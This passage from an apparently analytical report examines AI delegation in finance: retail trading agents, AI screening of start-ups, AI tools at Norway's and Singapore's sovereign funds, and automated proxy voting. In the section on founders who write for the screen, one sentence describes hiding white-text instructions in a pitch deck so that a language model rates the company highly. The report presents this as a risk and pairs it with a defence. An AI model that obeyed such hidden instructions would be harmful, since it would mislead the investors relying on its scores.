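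Robinhood also says that agents transact on its platform nearly 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Most of these transactions are probably requests for prices or account data. If they were all trades of only $10, they would add up to about $300 million a day, more than the $250 million that Robinhood reported in the accounts a month later.

Surveys give a very different impression. In one by the consultancy EY, 11% of consumers worldwide said they let AI manage their finances with little or no human input, according to InvestmentNews' *Half of investors now turning to AI for financial decisions* (2026). But "finances" can include budgeting, and people may count an automatic savings transfer as AI. Robinhood's figure is better evidence about investing, although it covers only one broker.

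Neil McDonald, Moomoo's US chief executive, estimated that agents could execute about 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. His company offers these agents, and no published data yet confirm his estimate. Futu's second-quarter operational highlights (2026) list total volume of HK$6.42 trillion but not the agents' share. Volume fell to HK$5.01 trillion in the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Futu Holdings Q3 2026* (2026), so a rising agent share would not necessarily mean that agents traded more.

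Even if the forecast comes true, agents might control very little of customers' savings. Futu's clients had HK$1.40 trillion at the end of June. If agents had run 1% of that, or HK$14 billion, they would have had to trade HK$1.28 trillion to account for 20% of the second quarter's volume. That is about one and a half times the value of their accounts every trading day, which day traders can manage. The forecast may also count orders that a customer confirmed, which would be at level 2.

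### Lucky accounts and concentrated portfolios

Evidence on agents' results is mostly anecdotal. The 19-year-old investor whose options agent appeared in the first section says his account grew from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months. If a worthless strategy had one chance in a thousand of doing that well, about 150 of 150,000 users would do so by luck, and reporters would be more likely to hear from them than from users who lost money.

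In a working paper distributed by the National Bureau of Economic Research, researchers asked AI models for a general investment strategy. The models recommended concentrated portfolios of expensive, much-publicised companies, and these portfolios did not appear to do better than passive benchmarks. A saver who moved from a robo-adviser to an agent that invested this way would lose the diversification that seems to be the main benefit of robo-advice. The study tested recommendations, not live accounts, and people who use agents may give them more specific instructions.

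Costs are also easy to overlook in a small account. Robinhood offers one cheaper model free until the end of 2026 and charges for the others by the amount of text they process. It expects the cost of most transactions to be negligible. But a customer who spent $5 a month on research for a $1,700 account would pay $60 a year, or 3.5% of the account, compared with $4.25, or 0.25%, at a typical robo-adviser.

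### What the saver reviews

| Product | What the saver approves before a trade | What she can do afterwards | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser | Her answers and the proposed portfolio, once | Change her risk score or withdraw | 3 |
| Public's agents | The rules, once for each strategy | Read the log; pause, edit or stop the agent | 3 |
| Moomoo in Australia and New Zealand | Every order | Change the agent she has connected | 2 |
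| Robinhood, with confirmation | Every order | See each trade; disconnect the agent | 2 |
| Robinhood, without confirmation | Her instructions and the limits | See each trade; disconnect the agent | 3, or 4 if she ignores the notifications |

Robo-advisers and Public's agents are at level 3 because the software trades within limits that the saver approved earlier. The AI that drafts Public's rules is at level 2. Robinhood's agents can make a new judgement each time they check the market, so a saver who approves their instructions knows less about what they will buy.

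A robo-adviser's client can ignore her account for years without moving it to level 4, as long as the firm's staff monitor the software. Robinhood says that hosting an agent is not financial advice, so if a customer stops reading her agent's notifications, probably nobody is judging whether its trades make sense.

The separate account limits the damage, because an agent that buys shares without borrowing can lose no more than the customer deposited. But a cap on the size of each trade does not limit the number of trades. Suppose an agent with $2,000 makes 20 trades of $200 a day, each within the customer's cap and each costing 0.1%. The trading costs are $4 a day, or $1,000 over a year of 250 trading days, which is half of her money.

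## Algorithms that screen start-ups and buyouts

Few venture capital and buyout firms let software decide which companies to fund, but many now use it to screen companies, which means choosing the ones that people will consider. A saver can look up what her trading agent bought, but it is much harder to see which companies screening software left out.

### A funnel of 10,000 companies

Suppose a venture capital firm hears of 10,000 start-ups in a year. Software cuts them to a shortlist of 200, the partners meet 20, and the firm funds 4. Suppose also that 50 of the 10,000 would become large successes if funded, and that 30 of those are on the shortlist.

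| Group | Companies | Future large successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All start-ups | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Shortlist | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Rejected by the software | 9,800 | 20 | 0.2% |

This is a good screen because the share of successes is 30 times as high in the shortlist as in the full list. The firm needs some way to shorten the list, since reading about all 10,000 companies at two hours each would keep ten analysts busy for a year. But the partners cannot fund any of the 20 successes that the software rejected, even if their judgement is perfect.

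This hardly hurts the firm, which can fund only four companies and has 30 good ones to choose from, but it hurts the 20 rejected companies if they cannot find money elsewhere. If five firms each miss 40% of successes at random, the chance that all five miss a given successful company is only 1% (0.4⁵). If they all use the same software with the same settings, the chance is 40%. Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues interviewed 30 people at venture firms that use AI heavily for *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (2026), and found that many smaller firms rely on commercial databases and set their own filters. They expect firms' AI tools to become more alike, since most use widely available information, but they do not expect every firm to end up with the same strategy.

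Checking the rejected companies is difficult. If partners read 100 of the 9,800 at random, they have less than a one-in-five chance of picking any of the 20 future successes, and they might not recognise one if they did. A firm learns more by recording every rejection and looking up what became of the companies years later.

Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, did this for a Chicago firm that invests in very young companies. From 2015 to 2021 the firm considered 8,815 deals, analysed 366 in depth and funded 114. Of the 8,290 companies that Jang and Kaplan followed, about 10%, or roughly 830, later raised at least $10 million. By their percentages, the firm had analysed only about 75 of those 830 in depth, and the other nine in ten had dropped out at the first cut. The firm could not have funded all 830, and it passed on some because of their location or industry.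 But far more of them dropped out at the first cut than partners could have turned down later.

### What the systems read and recommend

EQT, a Swedish private equity group, started its Motherbrain system in 2016 to find start-ups for its venture arm because "no human can rate them all", according to EQT's *Motherbrain*. The system sifts data on companies, sends each lead to the staff member best suited to it and learns from how staff respond. In conference slides from 2022, EQT credited it with 15 investments, including three unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) and one company that the software firm Workday bought for $700 million.

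EQT says its venture arm has backed more than 140 founding teams, so 15 would be about 11%. The count of 140 is more recent than the 15, so Motherbrain's share in 2022 was probably higher. It is also unclear how many of the 15 the staff would have found without Motherbrain. The venture arm has raised €2.6 billion across three funds, according to Tech.eu's *How EQT uses AI to see the startup world differently* (2025). EQT's buyout teams can also use the system, for example to search for a company's competitors or for smaller firms that a company EQT already owns could buy, known as add-ons.

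SignalFire, an American venture firm with about $3 billion under management, built a platform called Beacon. Its sourcing tool uses signals such as the make-up of a start-up's team, its growth and its competitive position, according to AI Engineer's *Venture capital and applied AI*. According to SignalFire's *Beacon AI*, the platform tracks 80 million companies and 650 million employees, and the firm uses it to research "100%" of potential investments. That percentage does not show how many deals Beacon found, because the firm would also use it to research a start-up that a friend had recommended.

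Correlation Ventures, also American, spent nearly a decade building a database of venture investments and their outcomes, and its team considers only deals that look attractive in its model, according to MedCity News. It invests up to $2 million alongside other firms and takes no board seat. It invested $1.25 million in a drug company, Aldea, after two weeks and a few phone calls, according to MIT Technology Review. A partner at the firm that led the round said such a decision would normally take at least three months. By January 2017 Correlation had backed 121 companies, according to FinSMEs (2017). If it kept to its rule, all of them had looked attractive in the model. But another investor had usually agreed to lead the round first, so the model was mostly screening deals that people already liked.

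Language models let firms screen more kinds of material by turning pitch decks, websites, call transcripts and financial files into fields that software can compare and score. In a survey of European venture investors reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Venture Capital operations* (Ronco and Barontini, 2025), AI use had risen markedly since 2022, and screening was the most common use. One firm in the Oxford interviews puts about 1,000 leads a week through its system and keeps a few dozen. Another estimates that only the top 5% to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention.

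Other tools examine companies that pass the screen. Startup Due Dil, built by a partner at the venture firm SMRK, uses ten AI agents to check founders' claims and look for risks in about ten minutes, according to Tech.eu's *Inside Startup Due Dil* (2026). Some firms have an agent criticise an investment memo before the partners meet. Several tried asking a model for an indicative vote, but found it too agreeable or too fragile to count as an independent opinion.

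Two of the firms interviewed went further. One has an investment committee of two partners and a model, and discusses a deal only if the model rates it favourably. The other has no committee and invests automatically when several models agree, always on preset terms and never as the lead investor. It ignores founders' characteristics, which it considers too noisy, and judges a company by the record of its earlier investors.

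On this report's scale, rejecting companies and funding them can be at different levels:

| Firm | Rejecting companies | Funding companies |
|---|---|---|
| EQT's venture arm | 2: staff assess Motherbrain's leads and find others themselves | 1 |
| Typical firm with a scoring threshold | 3 if staff audit the rejections, 4 if they do not | 1 |
| Correlation Ventures | 3: the model can veto a deal | 2 |
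| Firm without a committee | 3 | 3 |

None of the estimates of capital under software's control includes the rejections, because the money never moves.

### Comparing algorithms with investors

The best-known study is by Diag Davenport, who examined 16,054 start-ups that had attended leading accelerators (short training programmes for new companies) between 2009 and 2016. Investors had put more than $9 billion into them. Davenport trained a model on the 2009–2013 group and tested it on the 2014–2016 group, according to LeCompte's *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?*. About half of the investments were predictably bad, meaning that their forecast return was lower than the investor could have earned elsewhere, for example in an index fund. Replacing them would have raised investors' returns by 10%, or about $900 million, before costs. Davenport's explanation, reported in Chicago Booth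 Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022), is that investors rely too heavily on founders' backgrounds, especially when the start-up is weak.

Companies that the model rated poorly reached a sale, stock-market listing or late funding round only 5% of the time, according to Institutional Investor's *Venture Capitalists Are Making Predictably Bad Investments*. That rate alone does not show whether they were bad investments, because a group with 5% exits breaks even when the average exit returns 20 times the money. One investment by Jang and Kaplan's firm, in a company that had raised less than $1 million, returned almost 70 times its cost. It was one of 63 investments that returned 2.5 times their cost on average, and without it the average would have been about 1.4. A model that selected companies likely to raise a lot of money would have rejected that company.

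Jang and Kaplan object that PitchBook, the source of Davenport's data, shows what is known about a company now, not what investors knew when they invested. If the model used information from after the investment, its apparent foresight is partly hindsight, the same fault as in a backtest on revised figures. His data also cover only companies that raised money, so they can show which investments were mistakes but not which rejections were.

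French administrative records help with the second problem because they include companies without venture funding. Lyonnet and Stern (2025) used these records in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* and found that investors backed some companies that were predictably poor and did not fund others that were predictably good. However, the records do not show which companies the investors had considered, and some of the unfunded ones may never have asked for money.

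The Chicago firm's own scores support part of the argument about founders. The firm rated each company it analysed on team, market, product and prospects for a sale or further funding. The team score best predicted which companies would raise $1 million, but it did not predict which would raise more than $10 million or which would survive. The market and product scores predicted both of those outcomes better. The firm's choices also show skill, since 32% of the companies it funded later raised more than $10 million, compared with 15% of those it analysed and turned down. The firm's money and help may explain some of the gap.

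Tests of language models have mostly measured tasks easier than predicting which start-ups will succeed. In *Generative AI-powered venture screening*, Vismara, Latifi and colleagues gave a language-model agent 61,814 young companies from the files of Freigeist Capital, a German venture firm where one of the researchers works. The agent sorted them into investment categories about as cleanly as a human analyst and 537 times faster, assuming the analyst spends two hours on each company. At ten minutes each, the agent would be about 45 times faster. The researchers did not test whether it could predict success, because funding itself makes a company more likely to succeed.

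They also summarise two earlier comparisons. In one, a start-up competition at a business school, a language model's ratings correlated at 0.52 with those of experienced investors, which measures agreement, not accuracy. In the other, an algorithm earned better returns than the average business angel (a person who invests their own money in start-ups) but worse returns than highly experienced angels.

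### Fewer failures and fewer rare successes

A venture firm's returns depend on rare events, so its records contain few examples of them. Suppose a familiar kind of start-up has a 30% chance of returning four times the investment, and an unfamiliar kind has a 1% chance of returning 200 times. The expected returns are 1.2 and 2.0 times the investment, so the unfamiliar kind is the better bet, but a screen that ranks companies by their chance of success will put it last. Ranking by expected return would fix this, but the model would have to estimate the 1% chance from data. If the firm has backed 100 unfamiliar start-ups, it has probably seen one success or none.

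Bonelli, in *Data-driven Investors*, found that venture firms that adopted machine learning and similar tools shifted towards start-ups whose businesses resembled ones investors had already explored. The firms became better at avoiding failures among these start-ups, but less likely to pick companies that achieved rare, major success.

Data tools can still widen the search in other ways. Crumling (2024), in *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists*, found that firms became more likely to invest outside their usual circles after adopting such tools. She dates adoption from the year a firm hires its first data scientist or similar specialist. Some firms may have made that hire because they had already decided to look further afield, which could explain part of the change. The two findings are compatible, since a firm can fund strangers in new cities whose business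 plans look familiar.

Machine learning's advantage may also shrink as more investors use it. Bissoto (2024) found that machine learning predicted venture outcomes better than simpler linear models, but that outcomes had become less predictable in recent years, possibly because some investors were already using machine learning.

### Sex, school and place

Lyonnet and Stern found that French investors favoured founders who were men, graduates of elite schools and based in Paris. Such founders succeeded more often, but investors exaggerated how much these traits mattered. A screening algorithm can reproduce this exaggeration, depending on what it is trained to predict.

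Suppose 6% of 1,000 elite-school founders would succeed if funded, as would 4% of 4,000 other founders. Investors fund 10% of the first group and 1% of the second. A model that learns to predict success should rate elite founders 1.5 times as highly as the others, but one that learns to predict who gets funding will rate them ten times as highly. The first model is hard to build because investors see outcomes only for the founders they funded. Those are 100 elite founders, with about six successes, and 40 others, with one or two.

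A general-purpose language model can be biased even without access to a firm's records. The evidence so far comes mainly from job applications and general questions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models rated identical CVs under different names. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models from nine companies and found bias in their moral judgements and in how they attributed stereotyped phrases to men or women, but the bias varied widely between models. It also cites earlier work in which models tended to favour women. A model could therefore favour either male or female founders, and a firm that changes its model may change the bias too.

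A small scoring bias matters more when a screen passes few companies. If scores follow a normal distribution and the screen passes the top 2%, marking one group down by a tenth of a standard deviation reduces its pass rate from 2% to about 1.6%, a loss of more than a fifth of its places. With a 50% pass rate, the same penalty would remove only 8% of the group's places. A firm can test for such bias by submitting the same pitch deck under different names, schools and cities and comparing the scores.

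Some firms hide founders' sex from the model or give less weight to elite schools and famous employers. Hiding a founder's sex helps less if other details reveal it, such as a women's college on a CV. Interviewees in the Oxford study also worried that some founders might get no score, since those with few connections may leave little data for the software to find.

### Why these choices weigh more per dollar

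When the $100 million fund from the first section buys $600,000 of a listed company's shares, the money goes to another investor, not to the company. If the fund had not bought the shares, someone else would own them. A start-up that raises $600,000 can pay four engineers $150,000 each for a year. If no investor funds it, it may close before it has a product. Because venture capital goes to the company itself, in what is called the primary market, a screening error can change which companies exist as well as who owns them.

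About 70% of the start-ups the Chicago firm heard of never raised $1 million from venture investors. Many were probably unsuitable, but some might have raised it after one more meeting. A meeting may also help a start-up that gets no investment. Gonzalez-Uribe, Klingler-Vidra and colleagues studied companies that a British venture firm considered and found, according to Jang and Kaplan, that those it analysed in depth tended to have better outcomes, even if it turned them down. Stronger companies may simply get more analysis, but a start-up that software rejects gets no questions or advice from the partners.

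The effect is smaller for buyouts, because a mature company's customers, revenue and years of accounts give a model more data, and a company that a buyout firm overlooks can usually carry on without it. The largest venture deals also depend little on screening. Venture investors put $698 billion into companies worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, and AI companies took 82.7% of the US total, according to Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*. Investors don't need software to notice the biggest of these companies. Screening matters most for small early rounds, where a few hundred thousand dollars can decide whether a company survives.

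### Founders who write for the screen

Some founders have started to adjust their websites and profiles to match the keywords and categories they think the software looks for, according to Hellmann and colleagues. Some investors see this as resourceful and count on a later meeting to separate substance from presentation.

That works only if the good companies still reach the meeting. Suppose 500 weak start-ups in the funnel learn to write pitches that score as well as the 200 on the shortlist. The partners still have time for only 200, so the software in effect picks them at random from 700, and the number of future successes on the list falls from 30 to about 9. Strong founders can restore their odds by writing for the screen too, but then everyone has spent effort on wording that doesn't help the partners judge the companies.

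AI lets founders write emails and pitch decks with almost no effort. Robbins (2026) reports in *VCs backed the AI boom. Now founders are burying them in slop* that venture investors now screen founders by how they use AI in these documents. A founder could also hide an instruction in a deck, in white text on a white page, for a language model to rate the company highly.

The best defence against manipulation is to score things that are hard to fake, such as customer payments or the number of staff, and to check claims against outside records before using a company's score. This suits companies with some history, but a founder with only an idea has no customers to count, and no agent can verify her forecast of a market ten years from now.

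## Generative AI at pension and sovereign wealth funds

Pension and sovereign wealth funds supply much of the money that hedge funds and venture firms invest. Some pension and sovereign wealth funds now use generative AI, mostly language models, to read documents, question proposed deals and assess the managers they hire. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, has described its use of AI in unusual detail. Its staff still make the investment decisions, but it expects to let AI agents make some of them.

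### From the saver to the company

Savers pay into a fund, the fund hires asset managers, and the managers buy shares in companies. At each step, one party limits what the next may do with the money.

The Norwegian public owns the Government Pension Fund Global through the state. The Ministry of Finance sets a benchmark of 70% shares and 30% bonds. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund through NBIM, which says it invests most of the money itself and gives about 5% to outside managers. The Business Times' *He runs the world's biggest sovereign wealth fund* reports that the fund owns on average about 1.5% of every listed company in the world.

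The ministry also limits how far NBIM may stray from the benchmark, to an expected tracking error of 1.25 percentage points. At the end of 2025, expected tracking error was 0.37 points, or about $8 billion on a fund of $2.1 trillion. The ministry's choices affect returns more. Shares returned 19.6% a year from 2023 to 2025 and bonds 4.3%, so a benchmark with 60% in shares would have returned about 1.5 points a year less than the actual one, four times NBIM's expected tracking error.

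An AI tool used by an asset owner can affect many managers at once. Suppose a pension fund divides its money equally among 20 managers, and the gap between each manager's yearly return and its benchmark has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the gaps are independent, they partly cancel, and the whole fund's gap has a standard deviation of 4/√20, or about 0.9 points. Now suppose the fund rates all 20 with one AI tool that wrongly favours managers who buy recent winners. The fund moves money to those managers, the others start to imitate them, and the portfolios grow more alike. If they became identical, the standard deviation would return to 4 points, even though every manager had followed its mandate.

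### What the funds use AI for

Staff use AI most for reading. About half of NBIM's 700 employees write their own tools with Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to Geo News' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026). Some of these tools monitor the roughly 7,000 companies the fund owns. Within 24 hours of a purchase, they flag possible links to forced labour, corruption or fraud, and staff check each warning before acting on it, according to Globes' *אחת המשקיעות הגדולות בעולם חשפה כלי חדש לאיתור סיכונים*, which cites NBIM's 2025 responsible investment report.

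NBIM claims that it often sold such companies before the market reacted, and so avoided losses. Judging that claim would also require data on the cases in which it sold and no scandal followed. The check on warnings does not catch companies that the tools wrongly pass. NBIM's own analysts cover 748 companies, about a tenth of those it owns, so a problem the tools miss at one of the others could easily go unnoticed.

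In 2025 Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC described a prototype "virtual investment committee member" that draws on the fund's past knowledge to ask questions and challenge assumptions. About an hour after someone uploads the documents for a proposed deal, a GIC chatbot lists the main issues and the questions a committee might ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sovereign Fund GIC Uses AI 'Devil's Advocate' for Dealmaking* (2025). GIC describes the virtual member as asking questions but does not mention it voting, which puts it at level 1. Objections from a program that challenges every deal, good or bad, are useful only if they lead staff to find out something new.

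NBIM's equivalent is its Investment Simulator, which supported decisions in 159 share portfolios at the end of 2025. It shows managers the likely cost of an order as they place it and gives them feedback on their past decisions.

NBIM has connected Claude to a database of every outside manager's daily trades since 1998. Thomas Larsen, who leads this work, can enter one manager's portfolio and see what the others in the same market did at the time, according to *Inside NBIM's AI playbook to hone investment edge* (2025). His seven portfolio managers oversee about 110 outside managers, who together manage more than $100 billion.

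A separate scoring system looks for habits in how managers trade, such as whether they make money on contrarian bets or after earnings announcements. Managers who time their trades well may get a suggestion to "swing bigger". Larsen says all ten outside managers who saw the system wanted to learn more about it. Their interest is weak evidence that the system is accurate, because any manager would want to know how a large client scores them.

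Some of the scores will be due to chance, as with backtests. If the system tested 110 managers for four habits each and none of the habits mattered, about 20 of the 440 results would still be more than two standard errors from zero. Advice to bet more also changes a parameter in practice, much like raising the 0.5% in the $100 million fund's position-size formula.

NBIM's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, says the fund has not automated its investment decisions. However, AI helps decide when to trade, and NBIM has fully automated parts of its bond trading. It also uses AI models to predict which companies will join or leave an index and to generate signals for its managers.

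| Task | Tool | Who decides | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | NBIM's monitoring tools | Staff check each warning | 1 |
| Challenging a decision | GIC's virtual committee member; NBIM's simulator | The committee or portfolio manager | 1 |
| Choosing outside managers | NBIM's database with Claude; its scoring system | NBIM's portfolio managers | 1 |
| Trading | NBIM's timing models and automated bond trading | People choose the investments; software executes some trades | 3 for the automated execution |

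Voting strains human review the most. NBIM voted on 334,302 proposals from 2023 to 2025, or about 160 per employee each year. The fund uses AI to collect information on companies for its work as a shareholder. Many asset managers use their own voting systems.

### A 20% gain, by the staff's own estimate

NBIM claims that AI has raised its productivity by more than 20%. Tangen (2026) told the Norwegian parliament, in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, that the figure comes from a survey in which employees reported on their own use. King (2026) reports in *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* that Tangen had set 20% as a goal three years earlier and had told staff to "get on board or find a new place to work". Employees who knew the target and the warning had a reason to report a high number.

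Anthropic's *20% time savings with Claude AI* is about the same fund. Anthropic sells the product, and its figure probably comes from NBIM's staff too, so it adds little independent support. The two claims also differ slightly, since someone who saves 20% of her time can do 25% more work.

NBIM's costs do not show whether AI has made its staff more productive. They fell from 0.030% of the fund in 2022 to 0.023% in 2025, but the fund's value rose by 71% over the same period, so costs in kroner probably grew by about 30%. Staff numbers rose from 572 to 678. NBIM may have done much more work with those people, but a better test would be to have some of them do a task with AI and others do the same task without it, then compare the time taken and the quality of the work.

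### When advice becomes delegation

Suppose an investment officer at a pension fund receives 100 AI recommendations a year on which managers to keep, and accepts 98. She is formally at level 2 whether she reads every recommendation and rejects the two bad ones, or approves them unread and refuses two for unrelated reasons, such as disliking a manager.

| | Reads everything | Approves unread |
|---|---|---|
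| Bad recommendations among the 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad ones refused | 2 | Probably 0 |
| Good ones refused | 0 | Probably 2 |
| Acceptance rate | 98% | 98% |

Other records help only a little, because an officer can leave a document open without reading it and can copy the AI's reasons into her own notes. It would take years to tell from the managers' returns whether the advice was good.

The fund can test whether the officer catches bad recommendations by planting errors. A colleague inserts recommendations with a known fault, such as a fee ten times too high or a manager that has broken its mandate, and counts how many the officer refuses. Five planted errors are enough to distinguish an officer who catches 90% of them from one who refuses 2% of all recommendations at random. The first will catch at least three of the five 99% of the time, while the second will refuse none of them 90% of the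 time.

The test has limits. Somebody has to stop the fund from acting on any planted recommendation she approves. She may read more carefully while she expects a test, and the colleague can only plant errors he has thought of. The test also doesn't measure how good the AI's ordinary advice is. To check that, a second officer could decide a sample of the cases without seeing the AI's recommendations. If he agreed with the AI on only 70 of 100, the first officer's 98 would suggest that the recommendations were swaying her, although either of them might be right.

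NBIM will need this kind of evidence if it carries out its plans. Stian Kirkeberg, its head of machine learning, expects that the fund will eventually trust agents to make some decisions while staff "just monitor" them. That would be a move from level 2 to level 3, and NBIM has held back because the tools still make errors. A natural way to justify the move is a long record of good proposals. If an agent made 300 proposals without an error, the fund could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 1%. But if staff approved proposals without reading them, undetected errors would appear in the record as successes, and careless approval at level 2 would produce the evidence for moving to level 3.

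Officers also need the skill to spot a bad recommendation. Larsen says he now asks AI to do the tasks his managers gave him as a junior analyst 12 years ago, and worries that this could destroy his "own pipeline of talent". Junior staff who never do the analysis themselves have fewer chances to learn from their own mistakes. The loss of skill might not appear for a decade, when those staff start signing off on recommendations.

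### A few suppliers

The market for large language models is "consolidating around a few frontier players", according to GIC's *Report on the Management of the Government's Portfolio for the Year 2025/26* (2026). A fund that builds its work around one model depends on the decisions of the supplier and the supplier's government.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including those in the United States, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). It restored access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

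The order would have covered most of the staff of a Norwegian fund. But Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available, so a tool running on one of them would have kept working. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, which could force other government contractors to stop using Claude (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). In both cases, customers could lose a tool because of a dispute they had no part in.

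NBIM has partnerships with several AI providers. A second supplier protects a fund against trouble at one company, but less so against an order from Washington if both suppliers are American. Models from Europe's main alternative, the French company Mistral, lag behind the American ones, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). A fund could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier can switch it off, but it would probably have to accept weaker results.

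A supplier can replace a model with a new version that gives different advice on the same documents. Staff might not notice this change, whereas an outage is obvious. A fund can check for it by keeping a fixed set of old cases and rerunning them after every change.

Asset owners that share a model may also act together, like the trading funds that sell the same stock on the same day. If ten funds each had $500 million with one manager and all followed the same model's rating of that manager, they might withdraw at the same time, and the manager would have to sell $5 billion of shares quickly. The risk is smaller in practice because funds give a model different data and instructions. NBIM, for example, has its own records of its managers' trades since 1998.

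### What public accountability adds and slows

Public scrutiny makes some claims easier to check. Tangen told parliament that NBIM had cut trading costs by 30%, or NOK 4.8 billion, between 2023 and 2025, and that AI was a significant part of the effort. In its review of the same three years, NBIM put the saving at NOK 5.8 billion and also credited reorganised trading teams, larger block trades and better market conditions. The two figures may use different definitions, but anyone can see the discrepancy, and a member of parliament can ask about it. Outsiders cannot compare Bridgewater's internal accounts with its public ones in the same way.

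The saving is also small compared with the results of the fund's other decisions. In 2025 the fund trailed its benchmark by 0.28 percentage points, or nearly NOK 60 billion, mainly because of its property investments.

Outside control also stops a fund from loosening its own limits. Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Tangen and the central bank's governor advised the ministry against capping the fund's holdings in single companies or sectors. The decision belongs to the ministry. An AI agent at NBIM would also be bound by the ministry's limits, which neither the agent nor the staff supervising it could change. At Two Sigma, by contrast, researchers could edit the parameters of their own live models.

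Public funds need time to change how they invest because they first have to persuade boards, ministries and compliance staff. At PSP Investments, which manages Canadian public pensions, the board set up a special committee to oversee a multi-year technology programme, and its directors meet the project's leaders between board meetings, according to PSP Investments' *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Larsen advises other funds to involve "all the people who can say no" early. Delay probably does such funds little harm, since a long-term investor is under less pressure to automate than a high-frequency trader, as Tangen points out.

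Norway's parliament could not tell from published reports and hearings whether officers at Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) read the AI recommendations they approve. To find out, it would have to ask NBIM how many recommendations its staff reject and how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

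## Algorithms that decide how shares are voted

Norges Bank Investment Management votes its shares for a single owner, the Norwegian state. Most asset managers vote on behalf of many clients at once, and a saver in a fund usually has little say in how its shares are voted.

A share gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and a vote on matters such as directors, executive pay and mergers. If a saver has $100 of a company's shares through an index fund, she gets any gain in their value, less the fund's fee, but the fund's manager decides how to vote them. Voting shares on behalf of their owners is called proxy voting. Institutional investors, mainly mutual funds and pension funds, cast more than 70% of votes, according to *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025).

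Managers earn little by voting well. Suppose one holds $7 billion of a company's shares for its clients, and a good vote raises the price by 1%. The clients gain $70 million, while a manager that charges 0.1% a year earns an extra $70,000. Voting also takes a lot of work. Vanguard reported voting on 184,521 items at 13,490 companies in 2022, and at ten minutes each, 17 people would need a year to handle them. *The AI Will Vote the Shares* (Levine, 2026) points out that almost none of these votes matters economically to an investor with a diversified portfolio.

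### What a 7% holding can decide

Suppose a manager holds 7% of a company's shares and the holders of 80% of the shares vote. The manager then casts 7/80, or 8.75%, of the votes. If everyone else splits evenly, the side the manager joins wins by 8.75 points, so switching sides moves the margin by 17.5 points. The manager decides the result whenever support among the other voters is between 45.2% and 54.8%.

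Few votes are close enough for one manager to decide. Average support for proposals submitted by shareholders was 27.9% in 2026, according to Broadridge data in Randall (2026), *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*. If a manager with 8.75% of the votes switched to supporting an average proposal, support would rise to only 36.7%. Three such managers would have to switch for it to pass, bringing support to 54.2%.

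Many shareholder votes are only advisory, including those on most shareholder proposals and the regular "say on pay" vote on executives' pay. Votes on mergers and contested board elections have direct consequences.

Shareholders who don't vote increase the weight of those who do. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) reports that about a third of the votes cast at Goldman Sachs in 2025 opposed $80 million of retention bonuses for two top executives, while the holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote. The bank now has a plan for automated voting. In September 2025, the SEC approved a programme that lets individual shareholders automatically follow the board's recommendations (Torrenzano, 2026, *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*). If all the unvoted Goldman shares had followed the board, the opposition would have fallen from 33%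 of the votes to 25%. Such a programme can run without AI, on a standing instruction that a shareholder may give once and then forget.

### Following ISS and Glass Lewis

Most managers buy help from proxy advisers, firms that recommend how investors should vote their shares. According to Banking Dive, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) had 48% of the market in 2021 and Glass Lewis had 42%, measured by the assets of the investors they advise.

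Advisers can also automate voting. ECGI's *Custom Proxy Advice and the Architecture of Shareholder Voice* describes how an adviser encodes a fund's views in a "policy engine", which recommends a vote on each item. The fund can accept the recommendation or override it by hand. If the software submits the votes, this is level 3 on the delegation scale when the fund's staff monitor them and level 4, which critics call "robovoting", when nobody at the fund monitors them.

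The best-known count of robovoters is from 2018, when the American Council for Capital Formation, an advocacy group that criticises proxy advisers, found 175 asset managers that voted with ISS over 95% of the time. Together they managed more than $5 trillion. But a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that a manager delegates its votes. ISS opposed only 3% of directors in uncontested S&P 500 elections in the first half of 2026, according to Teneo's *Staying Alive* (2026), so a fund that backed every director without reading any advice would have agreed with ISS 97% of the time. Alliance Advisors' *Top FTSE 100 Institutional Investors Alignment with ISS Glass Lewis* adds that advisers survey investors each year when they set their policies, so some of the agreement comes from advisers following investors.

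Using data from a major adviser, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick found in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (2026) that 80% of funds receive customised advice, which differs substantially from the adviser's standard recommendations. A fund that always accepts such advice still sets its own policy and delegates only its application. The researchers also compared the date of each vote with the date on which the software would have submitted it, and took a difference as a sign that someone had voted by hand.

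### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

On 7 January 2026, news organisations reported a memo in which JPMorgan's asset management arm said it would stop using outside advisers for votes at US companies. *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (Saini, 2026) reports that the division would instead rely on Proxy IQ, an in-house AI tool that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. The tool also gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues). JPMorgan planned to complete the change by the end of March.

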